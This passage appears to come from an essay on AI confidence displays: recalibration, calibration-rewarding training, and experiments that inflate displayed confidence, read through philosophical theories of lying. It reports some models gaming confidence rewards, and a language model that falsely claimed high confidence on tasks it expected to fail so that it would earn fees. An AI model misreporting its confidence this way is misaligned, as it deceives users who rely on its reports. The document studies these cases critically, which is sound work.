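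However, this defence would excuse any other shift. A divisor of 0.63, applied at the same step, turns 0.90 into 0.97. If the system's estimate is whatever comes out after the last step, then 0.97 is also a true self-report, and so is a display that shows 99% for every answer.

The designer fitted 2.59 to outcomes but picked 0.63 to influence doctors. A defender might reply that only 2.59 is therefore part of the system. But fitting to outcomes is a test of accuracy. If passing that test makes a number a true self-report, then a self-report is true whenever the forecast is, and the two readings no longer differ.

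### What the rest of the system uses

A more promising test is to check which number the rest of the system uses. Keeling and Street hold that a credence helps explain behaviour, and we can use that idea without assuming that the assistant has mental states.

Suppose the assistant also refers patients to a specialist whenever its confidence is below 0.80. If the referral rule uses 0.90 while the screen shows 0.70, the patient gets no referral, and the display is a false self-report because the assistant acts on a different estimate. If the referral rule uses 0.70 too, the patient is referred, and the display shows the number the assistant acts on. On this test, a correction changes the system's estimate, and not just its display, if the system's other decisions use the corrected number.

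This test doesn't excuse every shift. A designer who shows doctors 0.97 but keeps 0.90 in the referral rule has misstated the assistant's estimate. If the designer instead puts 0.97 into every rule, the screen reports the estimate correctly, but the estimate itself is worse. That display is still a false forecast, which seems the right criticism of it.

The test is inconclusive for an assistant that only shows a number, because nothing else uses the estimate. In that case the label is the best guide. "Model confidence: 70%" most naturally refers to the network that made the diagnosis, which gave 0.90. "Model confidence, adjusted for past accuracy: 70%" also covers the correction, and it is true.

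### How training can damage calibration

A developer can also train the model to give more accurate numbers without changing the display. One reason to do so is that the later training that makes a model helpful seems to weaken its ability to judge its own uncertainty, as Yona and colleagues noted. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that this training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy. One likely cause it gives is that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

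*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text, even small ones, are well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. The study compared three versions of Mistral 7B and concluded that later training can break this calibration. Asking a model to reason before answering can also break it. Models without the later training were underconfident on maths problems when they reasoned first, so correcting their numbers toward accuracy would mean raising them.

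The damage may be narrower than it looks. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested instruction-trained models only in the chat format, and asks whether these models are miscalibrated in general or only when they play the assistant. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that they are much more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user. If the hospital's 0.90 is inflated in this way, some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.70 comes from the chat format.

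Training for reasoning often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model was right 63% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.37 and a discrimination of 0.50, no better than a coin flip. A model that always stated 100% confidence would have the same calibration error and discrimination.

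### Rewarding the right number

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. The model states an answer and a confidence c, and the program subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for being right:

reward = 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward for a confidence of c is 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p. For the assistant's pneumonia diagnosis, where p is 0.70, the average reward is 0.49 for a confidence of 0.70, 0.45 for 0.90, and 0.42 for 0.97.

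Training also needs to reward right answers. With only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, marked 70%, would lose 0.21 on average. Adding a reward of 1 for a right answer raises the second answer's average to 0.49 and leaves the deliberate mistake at 0. This reward doesn't fix the problem with every penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, marked 50%, would average −0.19, so the deliberate mistake would score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some models game the confidence part of the reward in practice.

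On the questions used for training, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. On six other sets of questions, the error was still high at 0.21, but lower than the original model's 0.40 and the 0.46 of the model trained with the simple reward.

Researchers have since used the idea widely. Guo, Gu and colleagues arrived at the same reward, written as 2c − c² for a right answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the Brier score, and draws on the confidence the model expresses both while reasoning and with its answer. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model for medical decisions with a similar reward that works like a bet on the answer. A hospital with an assistant like that might not need to correct its stated confidence, because the assistant would state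 70% itself.

### Does the estimate move too?

A better stated number doesn't show that the training changed the model's estimate. It may only have changed what the model writes.

Guo, Gu and colleagues compared their model before and after training. Its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but most of the change was in the single token that gives the confidence, and the text of the reasoning was largely unaffected. The structure of the model's internal representations also changed little, with similarity scores close to 1 at every layer, where 1 means identical. The researchers conclude that the model already had a signal about the answer's reliability before training, and that training improved the translation of that signal into a stated number.

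Like temperature scaling, this training changed how an internal signal is converted to a percentage, but it also used information that the old stated number had left out. After training, only 3% of wrong answers had confidence above 0.5, compared with 69% after temperature scaling.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, changed a model's stated confidence without any training, by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it was stating that confidence. Varying the strength of the pattern moved the average confidence of Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems from 45% up to 86% or down to 18%. Their correction reads an estimate of accuracy from the activations and sets the strength so that the stated confidence matches it, which made calibration four to seven times better. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so its answers don't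 change.

A designer could use the same technique to show 86% on every screen. A number isn't the model's estimate just because the model wrote it or because it came from the last step of a program.

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) is a borderline case. Its method also intervenes inside the model while the model states its confidence, but only on answers that a probe classifies as wrong and overconfident. The intervention changes the model's internal workings, but it still adjusts the reported number.

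Comparing a model's final confidence number with its reasoning can also reveal false self-reports. Xi and colleagues tested a model whose developers had used a Brier score to train only the final number. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence during the reasoning. In 28% of those, the two numbers were more than 20 points apart, compared with 0.5% for the original model. If an assistant's reasoning mentions 85% and its last line gives 60%, at least one of those numbers is a false self-report.

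Xi and colleagues avoided this by training the model on examples in which both numbers had been changed. In one example, the model wrongly named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and put its confidence at about 85%. A probe of the model's activations gave 0.665, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 in both places and kept the answer and the rest of the reasoning. Training on 10,000 such examples cut the calibration error from 0.178 to 0.024 on trivia, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the three other sets of questions. After training, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in only 0.1% of the responses that had both.

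Xi and colleagues also tried replacing the probe's figure with the share of correct answers the model gave when asked the same question repeatedly. These shares were closer to the model's real accuracy on each question, but training on them gave worse results, with an error of 0.227 on the other sets. The researchers think this is probably because the probe's figure reflects something the network already represents, so the model can learn to state it for new questions. The observed accuracy also varies in ways that the network doesn't represent, which the model can only memorise question by question.

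If they are right, a corrected confidence number can reflect a model's internal state more accurately than the number the model stated. Suppose the hospital assistant stated 90% while its activations indicated about 70%. Displaying 0.70 would be accurate both as a forecast and as a self-report of the internal signal, while displaying 0.90 would be inaccurate as either.

A probe gets its percentages from fitting. When Xi and colleagues moved their trivia probe to maths problems, it still ranked right answers above wrong ones, but its probabilities were no longer reliable. This suggests that the ranking comes from the model, while the percentages depend on the outcomes researchers used to fit the probe. If so, there is no 0.90 or 0.70 in the activations until someone chooses a scale, and a display that shows such a number would have to state which scale it uses.

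## Raising the number above its accuracy to improve decisions

Recalibration moves a displayed number toward the share of answers that are right. A designer can use nearly the same arithmetic to move it away from that share, hoping the less accurate number will lead people to better decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues tried this with advice that was already roughly calibrated.

### The experiment

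Each participant answered 32 two-choice questions on one of four tasks: naming the period of a painting, matching a photo to a US city, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, or guessing someone's income level from census details. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale with one answer at each end, so the distance from the middle showed how sure they were. A marker then showed the AI's advice on the same scale, and they could move their pointer again. Confident answers raised their pay if right and lowered it if wrong.

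The "AI" advice was the average of answers that earlier participants had given without help. The researchers wanted advice that was less confident on hard questions than on easy ones, as such averages are. The advice's expected calibration error was 0.074, or about 7 percentage points. The researchers told participants that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but gave no feedback on individual questions.

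The researchers first recorded how 246 people used the unaltered advice. People changed their answers only about half the time, so they built a two-stage model of users. One small neural network predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and another predicts how far. Both use the person's first answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and education.

The researchers then looked for a way of changing the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. They used this function:

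displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × log-odds + β)))

The log-odds are those of the recommended answer, α is a slope and β is an offset. A slope of 1 and an offset of 0 leave the number unchanged. Platt scaling has the same form, but engineers fit it to whether the AI's answers were right. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted theirs to whether people's final answers would be right. With a slope of 1 and an offset of 1, the display changes like this:

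| Original confidence | Log-odds | Plus 1 | Displayed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 1.405 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.847 | 1.847 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 3.197 | 0.96 |

Their final offset was large, so the display jumped from undecided to fairly sure as soon as the advice favored either answer. They suggest that advice only helps people when its displayed confidence is high enough to make them reconsider.

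### What the raised numbers did

For the main test, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new US participants per task and randomly assigned each person to see either the original or the raised numbers. Participants' accuracy improved more with the raised numbers on nearly all the tasks. They then tried the same function, without refitting it, on 50 people in the UK for each of two tasks. The table shows the results with the raised numbers minus the results with the original ones.

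| Task (UK) | Final accuracy | Confidence in the right answer (scale from −1 to 1) | Share of answers people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | +8.5 points | +0.150 | +10.1 points |
| Cities | +1.7 points | +0.140 | +16.9 points |
| Both | +5.2 points | +0.149 | +14.3 points |

With the US and UK results combined, a gain in accuracy this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gain on individual tasks is much less certain, because only about 25 people saw each version. On the cities task, people changed many more answers but got few more right.

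The gains were largest where the advice was best. Advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, while people working alone in the first round were right 64% of the time. Almost anything that makes people follow such an adviser more often will help them. A follow-up on the paintings task supports this explanation. The researchers showed the same confidence level, near the top of the scale, for every answer. After adjusting for how sure people were at first, accuracy rose by 29.1 points with this constant display, compared with 28.5 for the raised numbers and 19.0 for the original ones. The constant display can't have helped people tell good advice from bad. The groups had only about 25 people each, and without the adjustment the differences were much smaller.

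The original advice may also have been underconfident about paintings. The average advice was similar across tasks, although it was right 90% of the time on paintings and 78% on sarcasm. The calibration error of 0.074 doesn't show whether it was underconfident, because it pools all four tasks and doesn't give the direction of the error. If it was, raising the number partly corrected the advice on paintings, the task with the largest gain in the UK.

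### False on both readings

Suppose the hospital buys a better diagnostic assistant, whose diagnoses are right 70% of the time when its internal estimate is 0.70. A display of 0.70 is then true both as a report of the estimate and as a forecast, and a display of 0.86 is 16 points too high as either. The designer who changed 0.90 to 0.70 for the old assistant could at least say that the new number was a true forecast, but a designer who displays 0.86 here can't defend it as a true report or a true forecast.

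The experiment had no model, so the displayed number can hardly be read as a model's report of its own estimate. The closest thing to an internal estimate was the average position of earlier participants' pointers, and the raised number did not match that either.

Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead the user, and they say the method isn't yet suitable for practical use. They say they wanted to show why designers should study how people use advice. They also suggest thinking of raising the number as a nudge. People have poor intuitions about probability, so someone who sees a confidence of 0.7 "may not fully absorb the import of 0.7", and a higher number might help.

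If the problem is that people don't understand percentages well, a designer could change the format and keep the number accurate. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared four displays: no confidence, the raw probability, a calibrated probability and a calibrated frequency, which might read "right in 7 of 10 cases like this". Only the frequency display helped people adjust their reliance on the AI according to its uncertainty, although they relied on the AI too much with all four displays.

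### Do users discount the number?

A better defence of raising the number is that users already discount what they see. If a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, a doctor who sees 0.86 may discount it to 70% and end up with an accurate belief. The same doctor would discount a displayed 0.70 to something lower.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, built a display on this idea. They used a formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, for how heavily people weigh a stated probability p:

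w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.71, a value that earlier research fitted for Americans, the formula predicts that people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. Nizri and colleagues used the formula in reverse to choose the number that people would perceive as the accurate one. For an accurate 70%, that number is about 82%.

The researchers tested the display with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of rain, and 175 people deciding whether to approve loans. Ordinary recalibration cut the rain model's calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 but made almost no difference to how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also applied the backwards formula. People's stated trust in the system was about the same either way. Following predictions more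 closely doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, and the researchers don't report whether the decisions improved.

It also doesn't show what people believed. A person can accept that rain is 90% likely and still act as cautiously as if it were 79% likely. The same doubt applies to Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment. In one of their theoretical examples, people switch to the advice only when its confidence beats their own by at least 0.1, so someone who is 65% sure ignores advice at 0.70 but takes it at 0.80. That person accepts the adviser's number but overrates their own judgment. Raising the number would improve their decision by giving them a false belief about the adviser.

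Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, directly estimated how accurate people think an AI is when it shows a given confidence. They showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, and the AI's confidence. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence was the only clue to whether the AI was "right". People judged each of 50 answers and got immediate feedback. Li and Steyvers modelled perceived accuracy by applying a slope and an offset to the log-odds of the confidence, the same form as the function that raised the numbers in 2022.

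At the start, people had an average offset of 0.60 and an average slope of 0.69. With these values, a typical person takes a displayed 0.50 to mean about 0.65 and 0.70 to mean about 0.77, and takes 0.86 at face value. They discount only numbers above about 0.87, and only slightly. People varied a lot, but these averages don't support the claim that newcomers read 0.86 as 0.70.

### What happens when people learn

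In the same experiment, one group saw an overconfident AI, whose numbers had all been raised by one unit of log-odds, which turns 0.70 into 0.86. In the first ten rounds, this group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% in the group that saw the original numbers. By the last ten rounds, people had learned to undo the shift, and the figures were 19% and 18%.

If doctors come to read 0.86 as 0.70, the display no longer misleads them, but it also influences them no more than an accurate 0.70 would. To get the effect back, the designer would have to raise the number again. Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test for this, but they note that people may adapt to an altered display over time. Doctors might adapt much more slowly than people watching dots, because doctors often learn late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right.

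People can't undo a shift that gives different cases the same number, as isotonic regression can. A designer whose aims differ from the user's has a reason to make such a shift. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and tells the user "high" or "low". The paper proves that honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because if the user expects honesty, the agent does better by reporting "high" even when its chance is low. The user would put a failure after a "high" report down to bad luck, so the false report wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation.

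They then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour eliminated 68% of what users could have gained by delegating. Of that loss, 71% came from information missing from the reports, which even a user who fully understood the agent's strategy couldn't recover. Discounting reported confidence therefore protects users much less against a vendor who earns money from use than against a researcher who applies one fixed shift.

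### A third meaning, or only a good effect

If users discount the displayed number, so that 0.86 reliably leads them to a belief of 0.70, one could say that the number means the belief it produces. The display of 0.86 would then be true because the belief of 0.70 is accurate. This would be a third reading, alongside the self-report and forecast readings.

One difficulty is that people form different beliefs from the same display. A new doctor takes 0.86 at face value while a colleague has learned to subtract from it, so the display would be false for the new doctor and true for the colleague. It would also become true for the new doctor once they had learned to do the same, after a few months, though the display, the assistant and the patients had not changed.

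Another difficulty is that people pass on the raised number without the discount they apply to it themselves. A doctor who half-consciously treats 0.86 as 0.70 will still write "86%" in the patient's notes. If the hospital's protocol is to start antibiotics above 80%, the raised number will trigger treatment that the accurate one wouldn't.

Defining the number by its effects also requires choosing which effect counts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another group saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

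Accuracy rose by about three or four points in every group. People's own calibration improved only in the group with the cautious numbers, where the calibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The paper calls an AI's probability both a statement about the model and "an intervention on the human who receives it".

Numbers that were too low worked better in that experiment, whereas numbers that were too high worked better in the 2022 experiment. Both are better described as inaccurate numbers that are useful for different purposes. If a number's meaning depended on its effect, a hospital training new doctors would need a lower number than one trying to get today's diagnoses right, and both numbers would be true of the same patient. Murphy called this kind of benefit value, and it doesn't make a number true. If users correctly discount a raised number, that is a reason to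 call it harmless, but it doesn't make the number true either.

### Does the gain repeat?

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite of the 2022 result. In the study, 126 people judged which of three US cities a photo showed, with help from a pre-programmed AI whose accuracy was fixed at 70%. The AI's average displayed confidence differed between groups. People answered ten practice questions and then thirty more, with no feedback.

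| Average confidence shown | Share of advice people adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice | People who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points | No mismatch |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Raising the number made people follow the AI more, as it had in 2022, but this time their accuracy was nearly five points lower than that of the group that saw calibrated numbers.

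The most likely reason is that this AI was not much more accurate than the people. Participants working alone got about 65% of these photos right, so always following the AI would have gained them only five points. The group with calibrated numbers gained almost twelve points, which must have come from combining the advice with their own judgment. In the paintings task, the adviser was 26 points more accurate than people working alone, so following it more often almost always helped. Vodrahalli and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, along with the absence of experts such as doctors. The two studies also differed in how they raised the numbers, so the explanation remains untested.

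If it is right, a designer should be most reluctant to raise the number when users have expertise, as radiologists do. The designer would also need to know how well users perform without help, which hospitals rarely measure.

Telling people that a display was overconfident did not reliably improve their results. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback during practice. In the overconfident group, 74% recognised the overconfidence. They took less wrong advice than before but also rejected more right advice, and their gain of 8.0 points was not reliably different from the earlier 7.2. They also lost trust in the AI's answers, although these were as accurate as before. The same reaction might follow if a hospital raised its numbers and later had to admit it.

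Li and colleagues ask whether designers should be allowed to adjust displayed confidence with good intentions, and call for an industry standard. They warn that the same technique could steer people into choices that harm them.

### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a calibrated number may not be the most useful one, even to a rational person, if that person also has information of their own. This is a possible explanation for the 2022 result.

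Imagine four equally large groups of patients. The assistant sees only the X-ray, and the doctor has also examined the patient.

| Displayed confidence in pneumonia | Doctor's own suspicion | Patients who have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Strong | 90% |
| 0.60 | Weak | 30% |
| 0.80 | Strong | 80% |
| 0.80 | Weak | 80% |

The display is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the patients marked 0.60 have pneumonia and 80% of those marked 0.80 do. The doctor's suspicion is informative too. But among the patients the doctor strongly suspects, those marked 0.60 are more likely to have pneumonia than those marked 0.80. If treatment is worthwhile only when the chance of pneumonia is above 85%, the best policy is to treat the strongly suspected patients marked 0.60 and not those marked 0.80. No sensible doctor would discover that policy, because it means trusting the assistant more when it is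 less confident.

They propose calibrating the number separately within each level of the user's own confidence. The first two rows would then show 0.90 and 0.30, and the last two would stay at 0.80. A doctor who treats the patients with higher numbers would make the best decisions, and each number would still be a true forecast for its group. The number for patients in the first row would rise by 30 points, nearly twice the rise from 0.70 to 0.86. If that number is read as a report of the model's own estimate, however, it would become false unless the correction counts as part of the assistant.

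Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this approach with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, but in one group the researchers chose the visible cards so that the players' confidence and the AI's were poorly aligned. Recalibrating the AI's number to the players' own confidence modestly raised the rate at which they made the best guess, by about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was weak in rounds where the player's first guess had been poor.

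Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that calibration to the model's own information isn't enough if the doctor can further divide the patients the model groups together, as age divided the old assistant's patients. They also tested an automatic rule for combining a model's prediction with a simulated person's, using images of skin lesions. When the simulated person knew only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, the best-calibrated model gave the best combined predictions. When that person worked from the same image as the model, the worst-calibrated model gave the highest combined accuracy. In their theory, such results occur because the rule counts the same evidence twice.

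A formula did the combining in these results, so they don't show how a doctor would use a number on a screen. They do suggest that an accurate number is most valuable to someone who has separate information. The hospital can use that information to correct the display only if the doctor records a suspicion before seeing the number, which takes time and may be hard to enforce on a busy ward.

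## When the number is accurate but the model does not hold it

Suppose a hospital's assistant states its confidence in its written advice instead of showing a number beside it. The assistant's own estimate is 0.90, but the designer corrects this by making it write "There is a 70% chance that this is pneumonia." The sentence is accurate as a forecast, but if the assistant is the speaker, it is telling the doctor something it doesn't believe, which sounds like a lie.

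The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling someone a thing you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. It is uncertain whether a language model believes anything, but suppose the 0.90 is a real degree of belief. The designer could also be the liar. The encyclopedia notes that a person can lie through something that isn't a person, for instance by typing false answers into a cash machine, and a designer could likewise lie to a doctor through an assistant.

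### Can a true statement be a lie?

The traditional definition of lying doesn't require the statement to be false. The encyclopedia's example is Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which Fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. The prisoner believes his comrade is with his cousins, so he tells the guards he is in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. By the traditional definition the prisoner lied, although what he said happened to be true.

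Philosophers call this the subjective view of lying. On the rival objective view, a lie must also be false, so the prisoner only tried to lie. On this view, the assistant's 70% can't be a lie if it is a true forecast.

Both sides argue from examples, several of which appear in Viebahn's overview, *What does it take to tell a lie?* The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines fishing with a friend when their lines cross, so that he catches the big fish but thinks he caught the small one. He tells his father that he caught a very large fish, meaning to deceive him. Carson considers this an attempted lie. Andreas Stokke, who takes the subjective view, imagines a time when people thought rats grew out of wet dirt. A man who believes this wants his friend to fail an exam, so he tells him that rats are born from other rats. Stokke considers this a lie.

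Szutta (2024), in *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?*, discusses a man who had 20 liras in his pocket and says "I don't have 15 liras". He doesn't know that his pocket has a hole and some of the money has fallen out. We can decide whether he lied without counting the remaining coins, which is a problem for the view that a lie must be false. Szutta's explanation is that lying, like infidelity, depends primarily on what a person wills and only secondarily on how things turn out.

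Early evidence on ordinary judgments favoured the subjective view. Viebahn describes a 1981 study by Coleman and Kay in which a girl who wants to miss a test tells her mother that she is sick, and then turns out to have measles. A large majority of people judged that she had lied. Turri and Turri challenged this finding in *The Truth about Lying* (2015). In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house but says she is at the grocery store, where she happens to be. When people were asked only whether Jacob had lied or told the truth, 78% answered that he had lied. Turri and Turri suspected that people were adopting Jacob's point of view or using the word "lied" to show disapproval, so they gave another group a choice between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied". Only 10% of this group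 said he had actually lied, compared with 90% when Mary was somewhere else and the statement was false.

In *Lying despite telling the truth* (2016), Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann argued that these results are compatible with the subjective view. According to Viebahn, they suspected that the paired options led people to judge whether the statement was false. When they added to the first option that Jacob's statement turned out to be true, and gave this as the reason in the second, a clear majority said he had lied. Szutta describes a check in which a person made a promise and then failed to keep it. Offered "tried and succeeded" or "tried but failed", most participants said the person had failed to make a promise. That is plainly wrong, so answers to questions in this format aren't good evidence about lying either.

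The evidence therefore favours the subjective view. In a later paper, Turri and Turri suggest that falsity may be a central feature of the typical lie, a weaker claim that allows for a few lies that happen to be true.

The prisoner, the fisherman, Thomas and Jacob each say something true by luck while trying to deceive. The assistant's 70%, however, is accurate because the designer fitted it to the hospital's records to inform the doctor. A closer comparison is a press officer who reads out a correct statement that they privately doubt. Most people would treat the statement as the employer's and ask whether the employer believed it.

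### How far the belief is from the words

The examples so far involve people who are sure. A speaker who is 90% confident that the patient has pneumonia but says 70% only partly believes it, so the definition needs to cover degrees of belief.

Marsili argues in *Lying and Certainty* that a speaker lies only if they think their assertion is more likely to be false than true. The paper starts with a politician who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If he thinks this is probably false, he is lying, even though he isn't certain. If he thinks it is probably true, he has overstated his confidence, but Marsili doesn't count that as a lie. If he has no idea, the statement is bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that ignores whether it is true.

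When speakers add a word like "probably", they also express a degree of belief. Marsili calls such a statement insincere if that degree differs significantly from the speaker's actual degree of belief. Suppose a politician is 75% sure that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If he says "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction", he expresses 100% confidence. If he says "Perhaps", he expresses about 50%. The gap is 25 percentage points in both cases, but people tend to judge "certainly" as more insincere because "perhaps" sounds prudent.

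Marsili explains this difference by commitment. Words like "certainly" and "perhaps" change how firmly the speaker stands behind the claim, as "probably" does on Toulmin's account. Saying "certainly" commits the speaker more strongly, which makes insincerity more serious. Someone who says "perhaps" may only be raising a possibility rather than asserting anything, and on this account a person who isn't asserting can't be lying.

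With an estimate of 0.90, the corrected 0.70 understates the assistant's confidence by 20 points and the raised 0.97 overstates it by 7. Marsili ranks understating against overstating only when the gaps are equal, so the ranking doesn't show how many points of understatement are as bad as one point of overstatement. The claim that understating is more innocent is also harder to defend for percentages, because understating the probability of one answer overstates the probability that it is wrong. "70% likely to be pneumonia" also means "30% likely to be something else", and the assistant gives something else only 10%.

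Understating confidence can also manipulate people. In an example from Marsili, Luca wants to steal Pietro's winning lottery ticket before Pietro posts it, so he gives Pietro a wrong address for claiming the prize. He only wants to make Pietro unsure enough to go and check, leaving the ticket behind, and doesn't expect to be believed. A company that sells follow-up scans could similarly lower an assistant's accurate confidence of 0.90 to 0.70. Doctors would still think the patient probably had pneumonia, but more of them would order a scan.

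Marsili's earlier paper, *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (2014), argued that strong words can't turn a mildly insincere statement into a lie. Someone who is unsure whether it is raining in Madrid and says "It is definitely raining in Madrid" is guessing or bullshitting, but isn't lying, because they don't believe that rain is less likely than no rain. By that standard the assistant's 70% isn't a lie, because the assistant thinks pneumonia is much more likely than not. But a display of 99% from an assistant whose own estimate is 0.51 wouldn't be a lie either. That seems too lenient for a display, because the number is all it communicates.

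### Words that describe a state of mind

The verdict changes if words like "certainly" describe the speaker's confidence instead of expressing it. Marsili notes that "certainly p" could mean "I am certain that p". Someone who is only 90% sure and says "certainly p" would then be stating something they know to be false, so the ordinary rule for lying would apply. Marsili thinks people sometimes use such words this way, but usually don't, partly because otherwise anyone who said "certainly" a little too readily would be a liar.

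This objection has less force against a number with an explicit label. People use "certainly" loosely, but "Model confidence: 70%" is an exact claim about the model. If the designer knows that the model's estimate is 0.90, showing 0.70 under that label is knowingly stating something false, even with good records to support the 0.70. The same is true of showing 0.97, so neither the size nor the direction of the gap matters.

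The designer may still have a defence under the traditional definition of lying, which requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the false statement. The encyclopedia's example is a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home", meaning only that it is a bad time to call. The servant isn't lying if he thinks the visitor understands it that way. The designer is in the same position if every doctor on the ward knows that "model confidence" is the hospital's term for a figure corrected against its records, but not if the doctors take the words at face value.

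A designer who displays the uncorrected 0.90 can also deceive users without lying. Viebahn describes a doctor who saw a dying woman's son yesterday, when he was well, and knows he has since died. If she asks about him and the doctor answers "He's fine", most people would call it a lie. If the doctor answers "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", most would call it misleading. Displaying "Model confidence: 90%" while knowing about the 70% resembles the second answer.

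### Krauss's rule

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, proposes a different test, on which a person lies about something only if they expect that a hearer who trusts them will end up with a less accurate belief about it than before. Krauss calls this expected loss of accuracy *expected epistemic damage*. The loss matters because people need accurate degrees of belief to get what they want.

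Krauss argues for this by comparing nearby cases. Someone who is 60% sure it will rain and says it won't may not count as believing that it will rain, so on the standard definition they haven't lied. Yet they expose the hearer to the same kind of risk as a liar, though to a lesser degree. Krauss compares the standard definition to a law that counts taking $100 as theft but not taking $40.

Krauss's condition for lying also covers some speakers who think that what they say is true. Suppose a speaker is 51% sure of a claim and the hearer is 50% sure. The speaker states it flatly, and the hearer moves to 80%. By the speaker's own estimate, the hearer's confidence was 1 point too low before and is now 29 points too high. Marsili's rule doesn't count this as a lie.

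In Krauss's account, the speaker judges the damage by their own degree of belief. Most philosophers who work on accuracy think that a rational person expects their own degrees of belief to be more accurate than any alternative, since otherwise they would have reason to switch. So a speaker should expect a hearer to lose accuracy by moving away from the speaker's number.

### One display, judged from 0.90 and from 0.70

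Suppose a doctor examines a patient and is 80% sure that the patient has pneumonia, then sees the displayed 70% and adopts it. To apply Krauss's rule, we need her expected error, the Brier penalty the speaker should expect for her belief, before and after she sees the display. If the speaker's own probability is 0.90, the doctor's 0.80 has a 90% chance of a penalty of 0.04 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 0.64, so her expected error before the display is 0.10. The other figures are calculated the same way.

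| Doctor's confidence in pneumonia | Expected error for a speaker at 0.90 | Expected error for a speaker at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, before the display | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.70, after the display | 0.13 | 0.21 |

With the same number, doctor and patient, whether the display can be a lie depends on who the speaker is. If the speaker is the assistant, whose degree of belief is 0.90, it should expect the display to make the doctor's belief less accurate, so the display meets Krauss's condition for a lie. If the speaker is the designer, whose degree of belief is 0.70 based on the hospital's records, the expected error falls, so the display can't be a lie.

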